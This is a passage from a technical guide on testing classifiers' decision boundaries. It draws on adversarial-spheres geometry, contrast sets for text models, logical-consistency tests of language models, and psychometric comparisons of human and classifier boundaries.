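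A network with a fine boundary and one with a coarse boundary both recognize the compatible designs. They differ only on incompatible designs that are very similar to compatible ones, some of which the coarse boundary wrongly includes. A random test set contains few of these if compatible designs are rare, so the researchers conclude that the test set alone can't show which kind of boundary a network has learned.

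A tester can estimate how rare such cases are. Each design has 75 neighbours, since each of the 25 blocks has three other orientations. In the strip task, about 29 of a compatible design's neighbours are incompatible. If only one design in a million were compatible, 150,000 random designs would contain, on average, at most about four of these incompatible neighbours, so a tester could easily miss a coarse boundary.

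In the strip task, however, about one design in 219 is compatible. The 5 by 5 test set should therefore contain thousands of incompatible designs that are one rotation away from a compatible one, but the network misclassified only 29 incompatible designs as compatible. By this estimate, the ordinary test set is better evidence of a fine boundary than the researchers suggest. Their argument applies better to larger cells, where compatible designs are generally rarer.

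### Comparing random walks

To examine the boundary more directly, van Mastrigt and colleagues started from compatible designs and rotated one randomly chosen block at each step. They calculated how often the design was still compatible, or compatible again, after s steps, and fitted the results to

ρ(s) = αˢ + β(1 − αˢ⁻¹).

α is the probability that a compatible design stays compatible after one rotation, and β is the share of all designs that are compatible. The first term is the probability that the walk has never left the compatible class. The second is the probability that it left earlier and has since landed on a compatible design by chance.

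In the strip task, compatibility usually depends on a strip two blocks wide, and rotating a block outside the strip does not affect compatibility. Three of the five rows are outside the strip, so α should be about 3/5.

The researchers then repeated the walks using the networks' predictions instead of the calculated classes. The three-step probabilities in the table follow from the formula, with β taken from the test set.

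| | Strip task: calculated | Strip task: predicted | Extra-mode task: calculated | Extra-mode task: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence per step, α | 0.612 | 0.632 | 0.846 | 0.8514 |
| Never left after three steps, α³ | 0.229 | 0.252 | 0.606 | 0.617 |
| Compatible after three steps, including returns | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.689 | 0.698 |

The predicted class lasts slightly too long in both tasks, as it would if the learned boundary lay a little outside the true one. The difference may be partly due to chance. The researchers averaged results from 1,000 walks, and if each estimate uses only 1,000 walks in total, each value of α in the strip task is uncertain by about 0.01.

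The walks were more informative about network size. Networks with the fewest neurons in their hidden layer overestimated α, which means their boundaries were coarse. As the layer grew, the predicted share of compatible designs approached the true share before α approached its true value, so adding neurons kept refining the boundary after test performance had almost stopped improving. For 7 by 7 and 8 by 8 cells, even the larger networks overestimated α. The researchers expect more training data to help.

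Matching values of α don't prove that the two boundaries coincide everywhere, because the walk compares only their average shape. Suppose 46 of a compatible design's 75 neighbours are compatible. A network could wrongly reject 10 of these and wrongly accept 10 of the other 29. It would still classify 46 neighbours as compatible, so its persistence would be correct at 46/75, or 0.613, even though it had misclassified 20 neighbours.

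The same calculation is enough for a direct comparison. The tester can take 100 compatible designs, generate all 75 neighbours of each, and compare the calculated class with the prediction for all 7,500 neighbours. In the strip task, about 2,900 of these neighbours would be incompatible. Counting wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately keeps them from cancelling out. The starting designs should include some that the network misclassifies. Van Mastrigt and colleagues started the prediction walks from designs that the network had classified correctly, so the walks could easily miss compatible regions that it had classified as incompatible.

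### Rare errors in many dimensions

In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built a task with an even simpler rule. Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space. Half the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3, and the classifier must decide which sphere each point is on. The two surfaces are the whole validity domain. A learned boundary is correct if it lies entirely between them, so the reference is the band between radii 1 and 1.3.

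A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, classified 10 million random points from each sphere without error. Its average error rate is therefore below about 1.5 in 10 million, with 95% confidence.

Next, they searched for errors with projected gradient descent. After each gradient step, they moved the point back onto its original sphere, so its correct class could not change. This search did find errors. The nearest one it found to a random point on the inner sphere was 0.18 away on average, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The search found no errors for networks trained in fewer than 100 dimensions, although that doesn't prove there were none.

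Errors can be extremely rare and still close to almost every input because of the geometry of high-dimensional spheres. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is about 0.045 for n = 500. Almost the whole surface therefore lies close to any "equator". Suppose all the errors are in a single cap around one pole, which is the arrangement that keeps them furthest from the other points on average. If the cap covers 1% of the surface, its edge is only 2.33 standard deviations, or about 0.10, from the equator. In general, if a share μ of the inner sphere is misclassified, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

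Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) ÷ √n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ.

| Error rate on the inner sphere | Greatest possible average distance to an error, n = 500 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.27 |

From the first row to the last, the error rate falls by a factor of ten million, while the distance grows by a factor of only 2.6. Gilmer and colleagues also measured this distance for three network designs, at stages of training when errors were still common enough to count, and found it close to the limit.

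A simpler network allowed them to calculate the learned boundary exactly. After a rotation of the axes, the boundary is

c₁z₁² + c₂z₂² + … + c₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1.

Along axis i, the boundary lies at a radius of 1/√cᵢ, which is between 1 and 1.3 only if cᵢ is between 0.592 and 1. If cᵢ is 1.1, the radius is 0.953, so the boundary lies 0.047 inside the inner sphere.

With a million training points, this network also made no errors on 20 million random test points. Yet most of its 500 coefficients were outside the correct range (the study gives 325 in one place and 394 in another). Random points don't reveal this because each is spread across all 500 axes, with each zᵢ² close to 1/500, so the sum is close to the average coefficient, and coefficients that are too high offset those that are too low. Only a point concentrated on a few axes with wrong coefficients reveals the error. With 50 million training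 points, all 500 coefficients were correct.

In another experiment, the researchers set all the coefficients to correct values and then continued training. The average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps the search could find errors again. Training minimizes the average loss, which can fall even when the boundary no longer lies between the spheres in every direction.

A tester can also sometimes find such errors without a gradient search. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, moved each of a network's training points straight in or out to the other sphere. The network misclassified all the moved points, even though it did well on ordinary test data. *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) points out that the moved points have the same distribution as ordinary test data. They differ from it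 in being much closer to the training points. With radii of 1 and 1.3, a moved point would be 0.3 from its training point, while a random test point would typically be more than 1 from every training point. The learned boundary apparently bulges around the training points and passes beyond the other sphere. Training inputs are therefore good starting points for tests that cross the reference boundary.

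The task is easy because a point's distance from the centre shows which sphere it is on. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes features that let a simple classifier achieve nearly perfect accuracy even under attack. It also explains why comparing each point with its nearest known example fails. With the radii used by Gilmer and colleagues, a random point on the outer sphere is about 1.84 from another random point on that sphere, but only about 1.64 from a random point on the inner one.

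Gilmer and colleagues warn against applying their limit directly to images. For handwritten digits, they constructed a hypothetical error region that covered 1% of the images but was 6.59 away from an image on average. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away on average, so the geometry of digit images doesn't force errors to be that close. Their finding that a classifier can pass millions of random tests with a badly placed boundary does carry over, so the tester also has to search for errors where the labels are known.

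### Contrast sets for text

Usually no formula gives the correct label for a sentence, but an expert can change a few words and say whether the label changes. Gardner and colleagues applied this idea to ten English-language datasets by creating contrast sets. A contrast set is a group of small, expert-made edits of one test item, some of which change the correct label.

They define the local decision boundary around an item x as all inputs x′ within a distance ε of it, together with their correct labels:

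{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}.

A contrast set is any sample from this collection, usually one in which y′ differs from the label of x. Gardner and colleagues rely on experts to judge which edits are small and give no formula for the distance d.

The experts first listed the abilities the dataset was meant to test, then took items from its test set and edited them to test those abilities. In one item, the task is to judge whether a sentence about two photographs is true. The original sentence describes two similarly coloured dogs face to face. Changing "two" to "three", or "dogs" to "cats", makes it false. Most edits took one to three minutes, so a thousand took 17 to 50 hours. Edits of sentences for grammatical analysis took about 15 minutes each.

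A model is consistent on a contrast set only if it gets the original and all the edits right. The table shows scores for strong models of the time, mostly as percentages correct. The researchers also tested themselves on four datasets, making sure nobody answered items they had edited.

| Dataset and task | Model: original items | Model: edited items | Model: consistency | People: original, then edited |
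|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3, 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM: does an argument support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5, 90.3 |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | – |
| DROP: reasoning with numbers in a text | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | – |
| NLVR2: is a sentence about two photographs true? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 | – |
| MATRES: which event came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 | – |
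| Quoref: who or what does a phrase refer to? | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2, 88.4 |
| UD English: which word does a phrase modify? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | – |
| ROPES: applying a described effect to a new case | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0, 73.0 |
| MC-TACO: common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 | – |

The models scored lower on the edited items in every dataset, by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. On film reviews and arguments, people lost about a point or less, so greater difficulty is unlikely to explain the models' drop there. On Quoref, people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, so greater difficulty could explain up to half of the model's drop. Nobody reported human scores for DROP, where the model's score fell the most.

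Consistency scores are not comparable across datasets, because a model has more chances to fail when a set contains more edits. Each film review has one edit. If the model's mistakes on the original and the edit were independent, its consistency would be 0.938 × 0.842, or 79%, close to the 77.8% observed. BoolQ has almost five edits per set, and the same calculation gives about 17%. The observed score is 59%, which means the model's mistakes are concentrated in a minority of the sets.

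The grammar results are the clearest case of a boundary in the wrong place. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" describes the talks, but replacing it with "with great urgency" makes the phrase describe the demanding. Random guessing between two reasonable answers per sentence would get both sentences in a pair right 25% of the time, but the parser did so only 17.3% of the time. Gardner and colleagues infer that it nearly always chose according to the words before the phrase and ignored the phrase itself. The same parser scores 95.7% on a standard collection of newspaper text.

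A contrast set gives the tester a pair of inputs on opposite sides of the reference boundary, but no scale for measuring how far the model's boundary is from it. The edits also vary in size. In one film review, the editor changed the jokes from "copious" to "hilarious" and replaced a complaint about a missing connection with praise for a deep one. A model that needs much more praise than people do before it calls a review positive would still get this pair right. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets can reveal a misplaced boundary but can't confirm a correct one. To find where the label changes between the two versions, a tester would have to write intermediate versions and have people label them.

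### Editors' habits and failed edits

A model can learn an editor's habits. For example, if an editor usually makes statements false by inserting "not", a model that associates "not" with "false" will do well without understanding the statements. *LexFlip* (2026) raises this objection to its own test of legal language, which uses templates such as replacing the French word for "must" with the word for "may". The best method had trained on data with many similar negations and opposites, so its score might reflect familiarity with the form of the edits.

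Training results also suggest that people leave recognisable patterns in the text they edit. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) cites a 2020 study by Kaushik and colleagues, in which people revised documents just enough to change their labels. Classifiers trained on either the originals or the revisions failed on the other set. The failure of the revision-trained classifiers on the originals would be surprising if the revisions had contained only better evidence about the correct boundary.

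One safeguard is to build pairs from existing examples. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) builds contrast sets for multiple-choice questions by searching for matches among existing questions. This avoids the habits of an editing model, although the original question writers had habits too. A tester who uses written edits can divide the work among several editors and compare the model's scores on each editor's edits. The tester should also include edits that use the same words, such as "not", without changing the label, so that a model can't succeed by reacting to those words alone.

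Edits meant to change a label don't always do so. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) uses restaurant reviews that crowdworkers had edited to change the opinion of the food or the service. Five other people then labelled each version. In a sample of 529 edits, the majority judged that 89 (17%) had not changed the label as intended. The sample deliberately included extra failures, so the usual rate would be lower. A tester who trusted the editor's intention would mark a model wrong for correctly keeping its answer on one of these reviews.

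The study also tried using two language models to judge the edits. Keeping only the edits that both models approved raised the share of correct ones from 83% to 94%, but discarded half of the correct edits. Some were rejected for clumsy wording or other changes in meaning that the human labels didn't cover. A tester with plenty of edits may accept that loss, provided the models don't mainly discard the subtle edits closest to the boundary.

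Language models can also write the edits. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) describes 3,000 edits that Google's Gemini model made to sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, and Gemini made 500 edits for each of the six possible changes of label. The researchers checked a tenth by hand and judged the edits reliable. Gardner and colleagues had thought automatic methods poorly suited to edits that change the label, because a program would usually need to be able to do the task already. Current models can do many of these tasks, but they may fail to produce the edits whose labels they would get wrong.

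### Large language models as classifiers

The models in Gardner and colleagues' table date from 2020 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. Newer tests still show large differences between accuracy on single questions and consistency across related ones. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) rewrites logic questions in several ways, such as with the passive voice or a double negative, and measures how consistently a model answers the versions of each question.

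| Model | Accuracy on the original questions | Consistent families |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |

GPT-5.4-mini scored lowest, at 72.4%, on rewrites that turned "if A, then B" into "if not B, then not A", compared with 98.7% on rewrites into the passive voice. Letting it reason before answering raised its consistency to 85.4%. GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6% with reasoning, but scored 97.7% when questions about quantifiers (words such as "all" and "some") were excluded. Its failures were therefore concentrated in those questions, which the overall score alone does not show.

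These rewrites should preserve the meaning, so they test only whether the model changes its answer when it shouldn't. *DeltaLogic* (2026) also tests whether the model changes its answer when it should, by editing one premise of a logic problem. Inertia is how often the model keeps its old answer when an edit changes the correct label, and over-flip is how often it changes its answer when an edit leaves the correct label the same.

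When a language model acts as the classifier, its boundary depends partly on its instructions, so rewording them in effect creates a different classifier. In *LexFlip*, changing only the wording of a judge's instructions moved its result by 0.267, on a measure where the best method in the study scored 0.670. A tester should therefore finalize the instructions before the test and report them in full.

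## Comparing the boundary with human judgement

No calculation gives the point at which a 4 becomes a 9, so the reference boundary has to come from people. To measure how far the classifier's boundary is from theirs, the tester has to find where people and the classifier each change their answer on the same series of images.

### Fitting a psychometric curve

Psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures perception, has a standard method for finding where people place the boundary between two classes. The experimenter prepares a series of images that changes gradually from one class to the other, shows them in random order and asks each observer to choose a class for each image. Suppose a tester closes the open top of a handwritten 4 in small steps until it is a 9. Let t be the fraction of the gap that is closed, and suppose 100 people judge five of the images.

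| t | People who answer "9" | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 of 100 | 2.2% |
| 0.4 | 14 of 100 | 14.2% |
| 0.5 | 55 of 100 | 55.0% |
| 0.6 | 90 of 100 | 90.0% |
| 0.7 | 99 of 100 | 98.5% |

The fitted curve is a logistic function:

P("9") = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β(t − PSE))).

PSE is the point of subjective equality, the value of t at which half the answers are "9". The constant β sets how steeply the curve rises. The best fit has a PSE of 0.49 and a β of about 20. The slope at the PSE is β/4, or about 5, so increasing t by 0.01 near the PSE raises the share of "9" answers by about five percentage points.

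People sometimes press the wrong key, even for an obvious 4. Many fits include a small constant λ for this, so that the curve runs from λ to 1 − λ instead of from 0 to 1. Without it, a few mistakes on easy images can flatten the fitted curve.

The tester then bisects the same series with the classifier. If its prediction changes at 0.42, the displacement is 0.42 − 0.49 = −0.07, so the classifier switches to "9" too early.

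The uncertainty comes from the people, because the classifier gives the same answer every time. For n answers at each level, the standard error of the PSE is roughly

1 ÷ (β × √(sum of n × P × (1 − P) over the levels)).

The sum is about 49, so the standard error is 1 ÷ (20 × 7) ≈ 0.007, and the 95% interval for the displacement runs from about −0.084 to −0.056. The images at 0.3 and 0.7 contribute only 6% of the sum, but the tester still needs them to confirm that people clearly see a 4 near one end and a 9 near the other. The formula assumes independent answers, which may not hold if the same 100 people judge all five images. In that case, the tester can draw 100 of them at random with replacement, refit the curve, repeat this a thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

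That interval applies to one handwritten 4. To learn about 4s in general, the tester has to repeat the measurement on other 4s. If 20 series have an average displacement of −0.07 and a standard deviation of 0.06, the interval for the average is about −0.10 to −0.04. Adding observers to the first series would not narrow this interval.

The curve also gives the edges of the reference band. If the tester requires 90% agreement, the edges are at PSE ± ln(9)/β, or 0.38 and 0.60. The classifier's boundary at 0.42 is inside this band, since about 20% of people read a 9 there. If β were 60 instead of 20, the band would run from 0.45 to 0.53 and only 1.5% of people would read a 9 at 0.42. The classifier would then make clear errors with the same displacement of −0.07.

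### Ducks, rabbits and eight classifiers

Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, applied this method to computer-generated images of animals. Their starting point was a well-known drawing from 1899 that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. They used Stable Diffusion, an image generator that works from text. It turns a prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding, and they mixed the embeddings of "a duck" and "a rabbit":

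embedding(α) = (1 − α) × duck + α × rabbit.

They used five mixing levels, from α = 0.3 to 0.7, and six guidance scales, which control how strongly the generator follows the text. Ten random seeds for each combination gave 300 images.

Twenty people took part, and the researchers excluded one for unrealistic response patterns. Each of the other 19 saw every image for half a second and chose "duck" or "rabbit". The researchers fitted a curve for each person at each guidance scale and averaged the results. They then tested eight classifiers trained on ImageNet, including ResNet-50 and the older AlexNet. A second experiment with 20 people used images of elephants and rabbits.

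They report bias, which is the PSE minus 0.5. A negative bias means that an image needs less than half "rabbit" in its mixture to look like a rabbit. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

| Pair | Guidance scale | People | ResNet-50 | Range of the eight classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck–rabbit | 2.5 | −0.006 (−0.025 to 0.012) | −0.100 (−0.120 to −0.091) | −0.138 to −0.073 |
| Duck–rabbit | 7.5 | −0.020 (−0.036 to −0.007) | −0.081 (−0.093 to −0.072) | −0.101 to −0.045 |
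| Duck–rabbit | 15 | −0.015 (−0.030 to −0.003) | −0.064 (−0.075 to −0.054) | −0.070 to −0.036 |
| Elephant–rabbit | 2.5 | 0.026 (0.013 to 0.044) | 0.020 (0.008 to 0.035) | −0.009 to 0.031 |
| Elephant–rabbit | 7.5 | 0.001 (−0.012 to 0.014) | −0.010 (−0.019 to 0.001) | −0.039 to 0.023 |
| Elephant–rabbit | 15 | 0.013 (0.002 to 0.026) | −0.014 (−0.025 to −0.002) | −0.054 to 0.006 |

For ducks and rabbits, every classifier switched to "rabbit" earlier than people did, at every guidance scale. At a scale of 15, ResNet-50's displacement is −0.064 − (−0.015) = −0.049, with an interval of roughly ±0.017. Based on their curve, people would answer "rabbit" about one time in five at the point where ResNet-50 is evenly split.

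The elephant results are less clear. Hu, DuTell and colleagues conclude that people were again less biased than the classifiers, but at the lowest guidance scale people were further from 0.5 than seven of the eight classifiers. The results are more consistent when people's bias is subtracted from each classifier's. Seven classifiers switched to "rabbit" earlier than people in 41 of 42 comparisons, though often only slightly, while AlexNet usually leaned towards "elephant".

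Most classifiers also had steeper curves than people for ducks and rabbits. At a guidance scale of 15, the slope was 6.8 for people, between 8.5 and 9.0 for seven classifiers, and 3.9 for AlexNet. For elephants at the same scale, five of the eight classifiers had shallower curves than people. Many of the reported intervals for the slopes don't contain the estimate. For example, the estimate for people is 6.79, but its interval is 4.70 to 6.27. These intervals need correcting before they can be used.

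### Checking the design of the duck-rabbit study

The midpoint of the scale is halfway between two lists of numbers that represent text. Nothing guarantees that the generator turns it into an image halfway between two animals, so it shouldn't be treated as the correct boundary. Hu, DuTell and colleagues acknowledge that people's boundaries need not lie there. The displacement is one boundary minus the other, so it doesn't depend on the midpoint. Its size still depends on the scale, and it also changed with the generator's settings. ResNet-50's displacement was −0.094 at the lowest guidance scale, almost twice its value at the highest. A tester would need controls on the generator to attribute the displacement to the classifier.

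The researchers checked that the classifiers could recognise the generated animals. On 120 images made from a pure "duck" or "rabbit" prompt, seven classifiers made no mistakes and AlexNet made one. The classifiers can therefore recognise these ducks in general, but they may still be reacting to some flaw that appears only in mixtures.

The comparison also covers only five of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, two for ducks ("drake" and "red-breasted merganser") and three for rabbits ("wood rabbit", "hare" and "Angora"). The researchers averaged the softmax outputs within each group and rescaled the two averages to sum to 1. If they had added the outputs instead, the ratio of "rabbit" to "duck" would have been 1.5 times as large, and the classifiers' boundaries would have moved further towards the duck end of the scale, by about 0.01 to 0.02 with curves this steep.

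Rescaling leaves the other 995 classes out of the comparison. If a classifier gives "teapot" 0.9, the duck classes an average of 0.01 and the rabbit classes the same, the calculation treats the image as an even split between duck and rabbit, although the classifier would label it a teapot. ImageNet also has a goose class, which may take probability from the duck classes on a duck-like image and make "rabbit" look stronger in the comparison. People also had only two answers to choose from, so they could split evenly on a shapeless image that looked like neither animal.

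Finally, the researchers used each softmax output to simulate choices by as many observers as there were people. If "rabbit" had 0.6 after rescaling, a simulated observer answered "rabbit" with 60% probability. This let them fit the same curve to people and classifiers, but a real classifier would give the same label every time. The classifiers' intervals therefore measure the randomness of the simulation, and adding simulated observers would narrow them without adding evidence. The intervals also don't show how much the results would change with ten different random seeds.

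### How confidence affects the curve

Simulated choices make the result depend on how confident the classifier is, even if its labels don't change. Let m be the margin of "rabbit" over "duck" in a classifier with only these two classes. Dividing all its scores by a constant T gives

P("rabbit") = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m/T)).

A T above 1 makes the classifier less confident, and a T below 1 makes it more confident. When m is zero, the result is 0.5 for every T, so changing T doesn't move the tie on a single series, but doubling T halves the slope. A classifier may therefore have a steeper curve than people only because its softmax outputs are overconfident.

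The average over several series can cross 0.5 at a different place when T changes, even though the tie in each series stays fixed. For example, if the margin is 10(α − 0.6) in two series and 10(α − 0.1) in a third, the ties are at 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 for every T. The last column assumes that people's boundary is at 0.50.

| T | Where the average curve crosses 0.5 | Apparent displacement |
|---|---|---|
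| 0.5 | 0.545 | +0.045 |
| 1 | 0.495 | −0.005 |
| 2 | 0.452 | −0.048 |
| Labels only, no probabilities | 0.600 | +0.100 |

The classifier gives each image the same label in all four rows, but it appears to switch too late in one row and too early in another. When the outputs are very confident, the average follows the majority of the series, but when they are unconfident, a series with an extreme tie has more influence. The crossing doesn't move if the ties are spread evenly on both sides of their average.

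Grouping classes causes a further problem, because changing the temperature T can break a tie between two groups even for a single image. Suppose the exponentials of the scores are 4, 4 and 4 for the rabbit classes and 7 and 1 for the duck classes, so both averages are 4. Setting T = 2 replaces each number with its square root. The averages become 2 and 1.82, and the image counts as slightly more rabbit than duck.

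A tester can avoid the averaging problem by finding where the classifier's label changes in each series, subtracting people's boundary for that series, and then averaging the differences. This method doesn't need probabilities, but it needs enough answers from people on each series.

### Does a half-and-half mixture look half-and-half?

Collecting those answers is expensive, and assuming that people's boundary is at the midpoint would avoid the expense. *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* (Collins, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) tested this assumption with pixel blends of CIFAR-10 photographs. Mixup is a training method that gives a blend of two images the same blend of their labels, so an even mixture of a truck and a dog is labelled half truck and half dog.

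Seventy people chose, from 11 blends of each pair, the one they thought others would most likely see as an even mixture. Some stepped through the blends in order, and others saw them all at once, shuffled. Averaged over 249 pairs, the choices were close to the 50% blend. But for 101 pairs, people's choice was at least 15 percentage points away from it in at least one version of the experiment. Only nine pairs were that far away in every version, so noise or how people were asked may explain many of the rest.

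In a second experiment, 81 people were told which two classes each of 2,070 blends contained, then estimated the proportions. The median estimates followed an S-shaped curve because people exaggerated the larger share, but on average they placed the midpoint correctly. Estimates for individual images could be far off. For example, the average estimate for one even blend of a bird and a cat was 99% bird. People were less confident about even blends (0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1) than about blends with 10% of one image (0.79).

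The midpoint may therefore be a reasonable guess for an average over many pairs, but not for one series. Even the average may not hold for other kinds of series, because these blends superimpose two small photographs, while a generator produces an image of a single animal.

### The series from 4 to 9

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021), in *Categorical Perception*, built a more natural series between a handwritten 4 and a 9 by interpolating in an autoencoder's latent space. They then trained a small network on MNIST and measured the distance between neighbouring images in its hidden layers.

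Before training, the distances were roughly equal along the series. After training, they peaked clearly where the network's outputs for "4" and "9" crossed, and the peak was stronger in the deeper layer. People show a similar effect, called categorical perception. They tell two speech sounds apart more easily if one is a "ba" and the other a "da" than if both are "ba", even when the physical difference is the same.

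The study can't measure a displacement between the classifier's boundary and the human one, because no people judged the digits. But Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal used a useful method for combining many series, aligning each one at its own crossing before averaging the distances. Averaging unaligned series would have flattened the peak, just as it flattens a psychometric curve.

Such a peak, found by testing which neighbouring images people can most easily tell apart, shows only approximately where their boundary lies. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, calculated where the probability of a class is most sensitive to a small change in input, and found that this point is generally near the boundary rather than on it. For example, if class A has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an equally common class B has mean 3 and standard deviation 2, the classes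 tie at 1.42 but the sensitivity peaks at about 1.78. The two points coincide if both classes have the same spread. Asking people to name the digit avoids this error.

### When observers have different boundaries

A group's curve can be shallow because everyone is unsure about the middle images, or because each person has a sharp boundary in a different place. In the example with a PSE of 0.49, 20% of the answers at 0.42 are "9". Either each person answers "9" about a fifth of the time, or a fifth of the people always do. The tester can't tell which from one answer per person, and so needs repeated answers from some of the observers.

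In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that individual differences in reading digits are partly predictable. They used a diffusion model to generate digits near networks' decision boundaries and collected 116,715 answers from 246 people about 19,943 of these digits. They then trained networks on the answers. Networks adjusted to one person predicted that person's answers about five percentage points better than networks adjusted to the whole group. If the disagreements had been pure guesswork, adjusting the networks to individuals should not have helped.

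They also compared how uncertain a network was about each image with how much people disagreed about it. For one network design, the rank correlation was 0.08 before training on people's answers and 0.74 afterwards. Without that training, the network's uncertainty therefore barely predicted which of these boundary images people would disagree about, although the correlation might have been higher if easy digits had been included.

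*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability on Facial Expressions* extends the approach to facial expressions. The 2025 study collected 22,450 answers from 66 people and proposes that the boundaries between expressions differ from person to person.

The tester should report the spread of individual boundaries as well as the uncertainty of their average. If 100 people's boundaries average 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average is known to within about 0.01. A classifier whose boundary is at 0.42 differs clearly from the average person, but about 8% of people have a lower boundary than the classifier.

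### Requirements based on what people can still see

Human answers can also set a limit on a path with only one class, such as a photograph of a car that frost gradually covers. The classifier should keep answering "car" for as long as people can see one. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, turned this idea into requirements that a program can check.

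The researchers measured the damage to an image on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all visual information lost), using an established formula for image quality. About 2,000 people saw original and altered photographs for 200 milliseconds each and answered "car" or "not a car". The researchers grouped the images by damage and looked for the level at which people's accuracy fell detectably below their accuracy on the originals. This limit was 0.84 for frost, 0.98 for blur from poor focus, and 0.48 for random changes of colour and brightness. The first requirement is that, within these limits, a classifier must be at least as accurate as it is on the original photographs. The second, which needs no correct labels, limits how often its predictions may change.

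None of the 13 classifiers met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some shortfalls were tiny. For example, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 99.53% to 99.08% with random noise. One classifier failed more seriously, losing eight percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast.

The test is stricter for classifiers than for people. People's limit extends until the data show a drop in accuracy, whereas a classifier passes only if the data show that its accuracy has not dropped. A classifier whose true accuracy stayed the same would fail about 95% of the time. People's limit also depends on the number of answers. If their accuracy on the originals is 95%, a one-sided test with 100 answers at a given level detects a drop only when accuracy falls to about 91%, compared with about 94% for 1,000 answers, so a larger study would set a lower limit. Using a fixed tolerance for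 both people and classifiers, such as two percentage points, would avoid both problems.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, compared whole curves instead of thresholds. They collected answers from 7,718 people on 14 kinds of damage, this time with 16 classes. Their main index is

1 − (average amount by which people outperform the classifier) ÷ (people's average performance),

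where both averages run over all levels of damage. If people's average accuracy is 0.80 and the classifier falls short by 0.10 on average, the index is 0.875. Levels at which the classifier does better count as a shortfall of zero, so they can't offset failures elsewhere. No classifier matched people over the whole range, though a few were slightly better at some levels.

Both studies use an image-quality formula that applies to changes such as noise, blur and brightness. The formula can't measure how far a 4 has turned into a 9, because closing the gap at the top of the 4 doesn't lower the image's quality. The tester still needs a psychometric curve for a path between two classes.

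### When people are the wrong reference

If something other than human perception determines the class, people's answers measure only what people can see. A car under heavy frost is still a car after most people have stopped recognising it, so the tester should count the answer as correct if a classifier still recognises the car. The dental X-rays showed the opposite danger, that a classifier can match people's answers by missing the same lesions.

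The viewing conditions must also suit the purpose of the comparison. Hu, Salay and colleagues showed images for 200 milliseconds to make the comparison with a network fairer. That limit suits research on how people and machines see, but a clerk who checks a form can look at a doubtful digit for several seconds and compare it with the writer's other digits. If software will replace the clerk, the people who provide the reference judgements should have the same time and context.

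Observers may also come from the wrong population. In many European countries, people write a 1 with a long upstroke, which Americans may read as a 7. A panel of Americans would then put the boundary between 1 and 7 in the wrong place for European handwriting, even if they all agreed.

The point of subjective equality (PSE) also does not account for how common each class is or how serious each kind of error is. Observers who see equal numbers of healthy and diseased images, and face no penalty for missing a disease, have little reason to place their boundary where a hospital needs it.

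Agreement with people doesn't guarantee better performance on other measures. Collins and colleagues trained networks on blended images labeled with either the original mixing proportions or people's average estimates. The networks trained on people's estimates were somewhat worse at predicting how people label ordinary photographs, with an error of 1.78 against 1.65, though the intervals overlapped. When the labels also reflected how confident people were, the error fell to 1.48.

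## Deciding whether a measured gap is a fault in the classifier

In the earlier series from 4 to 9, people switch when 49% of the gap is closed, and the classifier under test switches at 42%. The displacement is −0.07, but the classifier's boundary may not be the cause. The generator may have drawn images that the classifier gets wrong and people get right, the path may be unusual, or the sample may be too small. If the cause is an unlucky training run, the classifier still has a fault, and only the remedy changes. Generators and paths usually take less effort to check than training runs, so it makes sense to start with them.

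### The generator and the path

People and the classifier judge the same generated images, so a flaw in the generator creates a displacement only if it affects their judgments differently. To look for such a flaw, the tester can repeat the earlier reconstruction check with real 4s and 9s, comparing the classifier's scores instead of its labels, because a flaw can lower the margin of every 4 without changing the label of a clear one.

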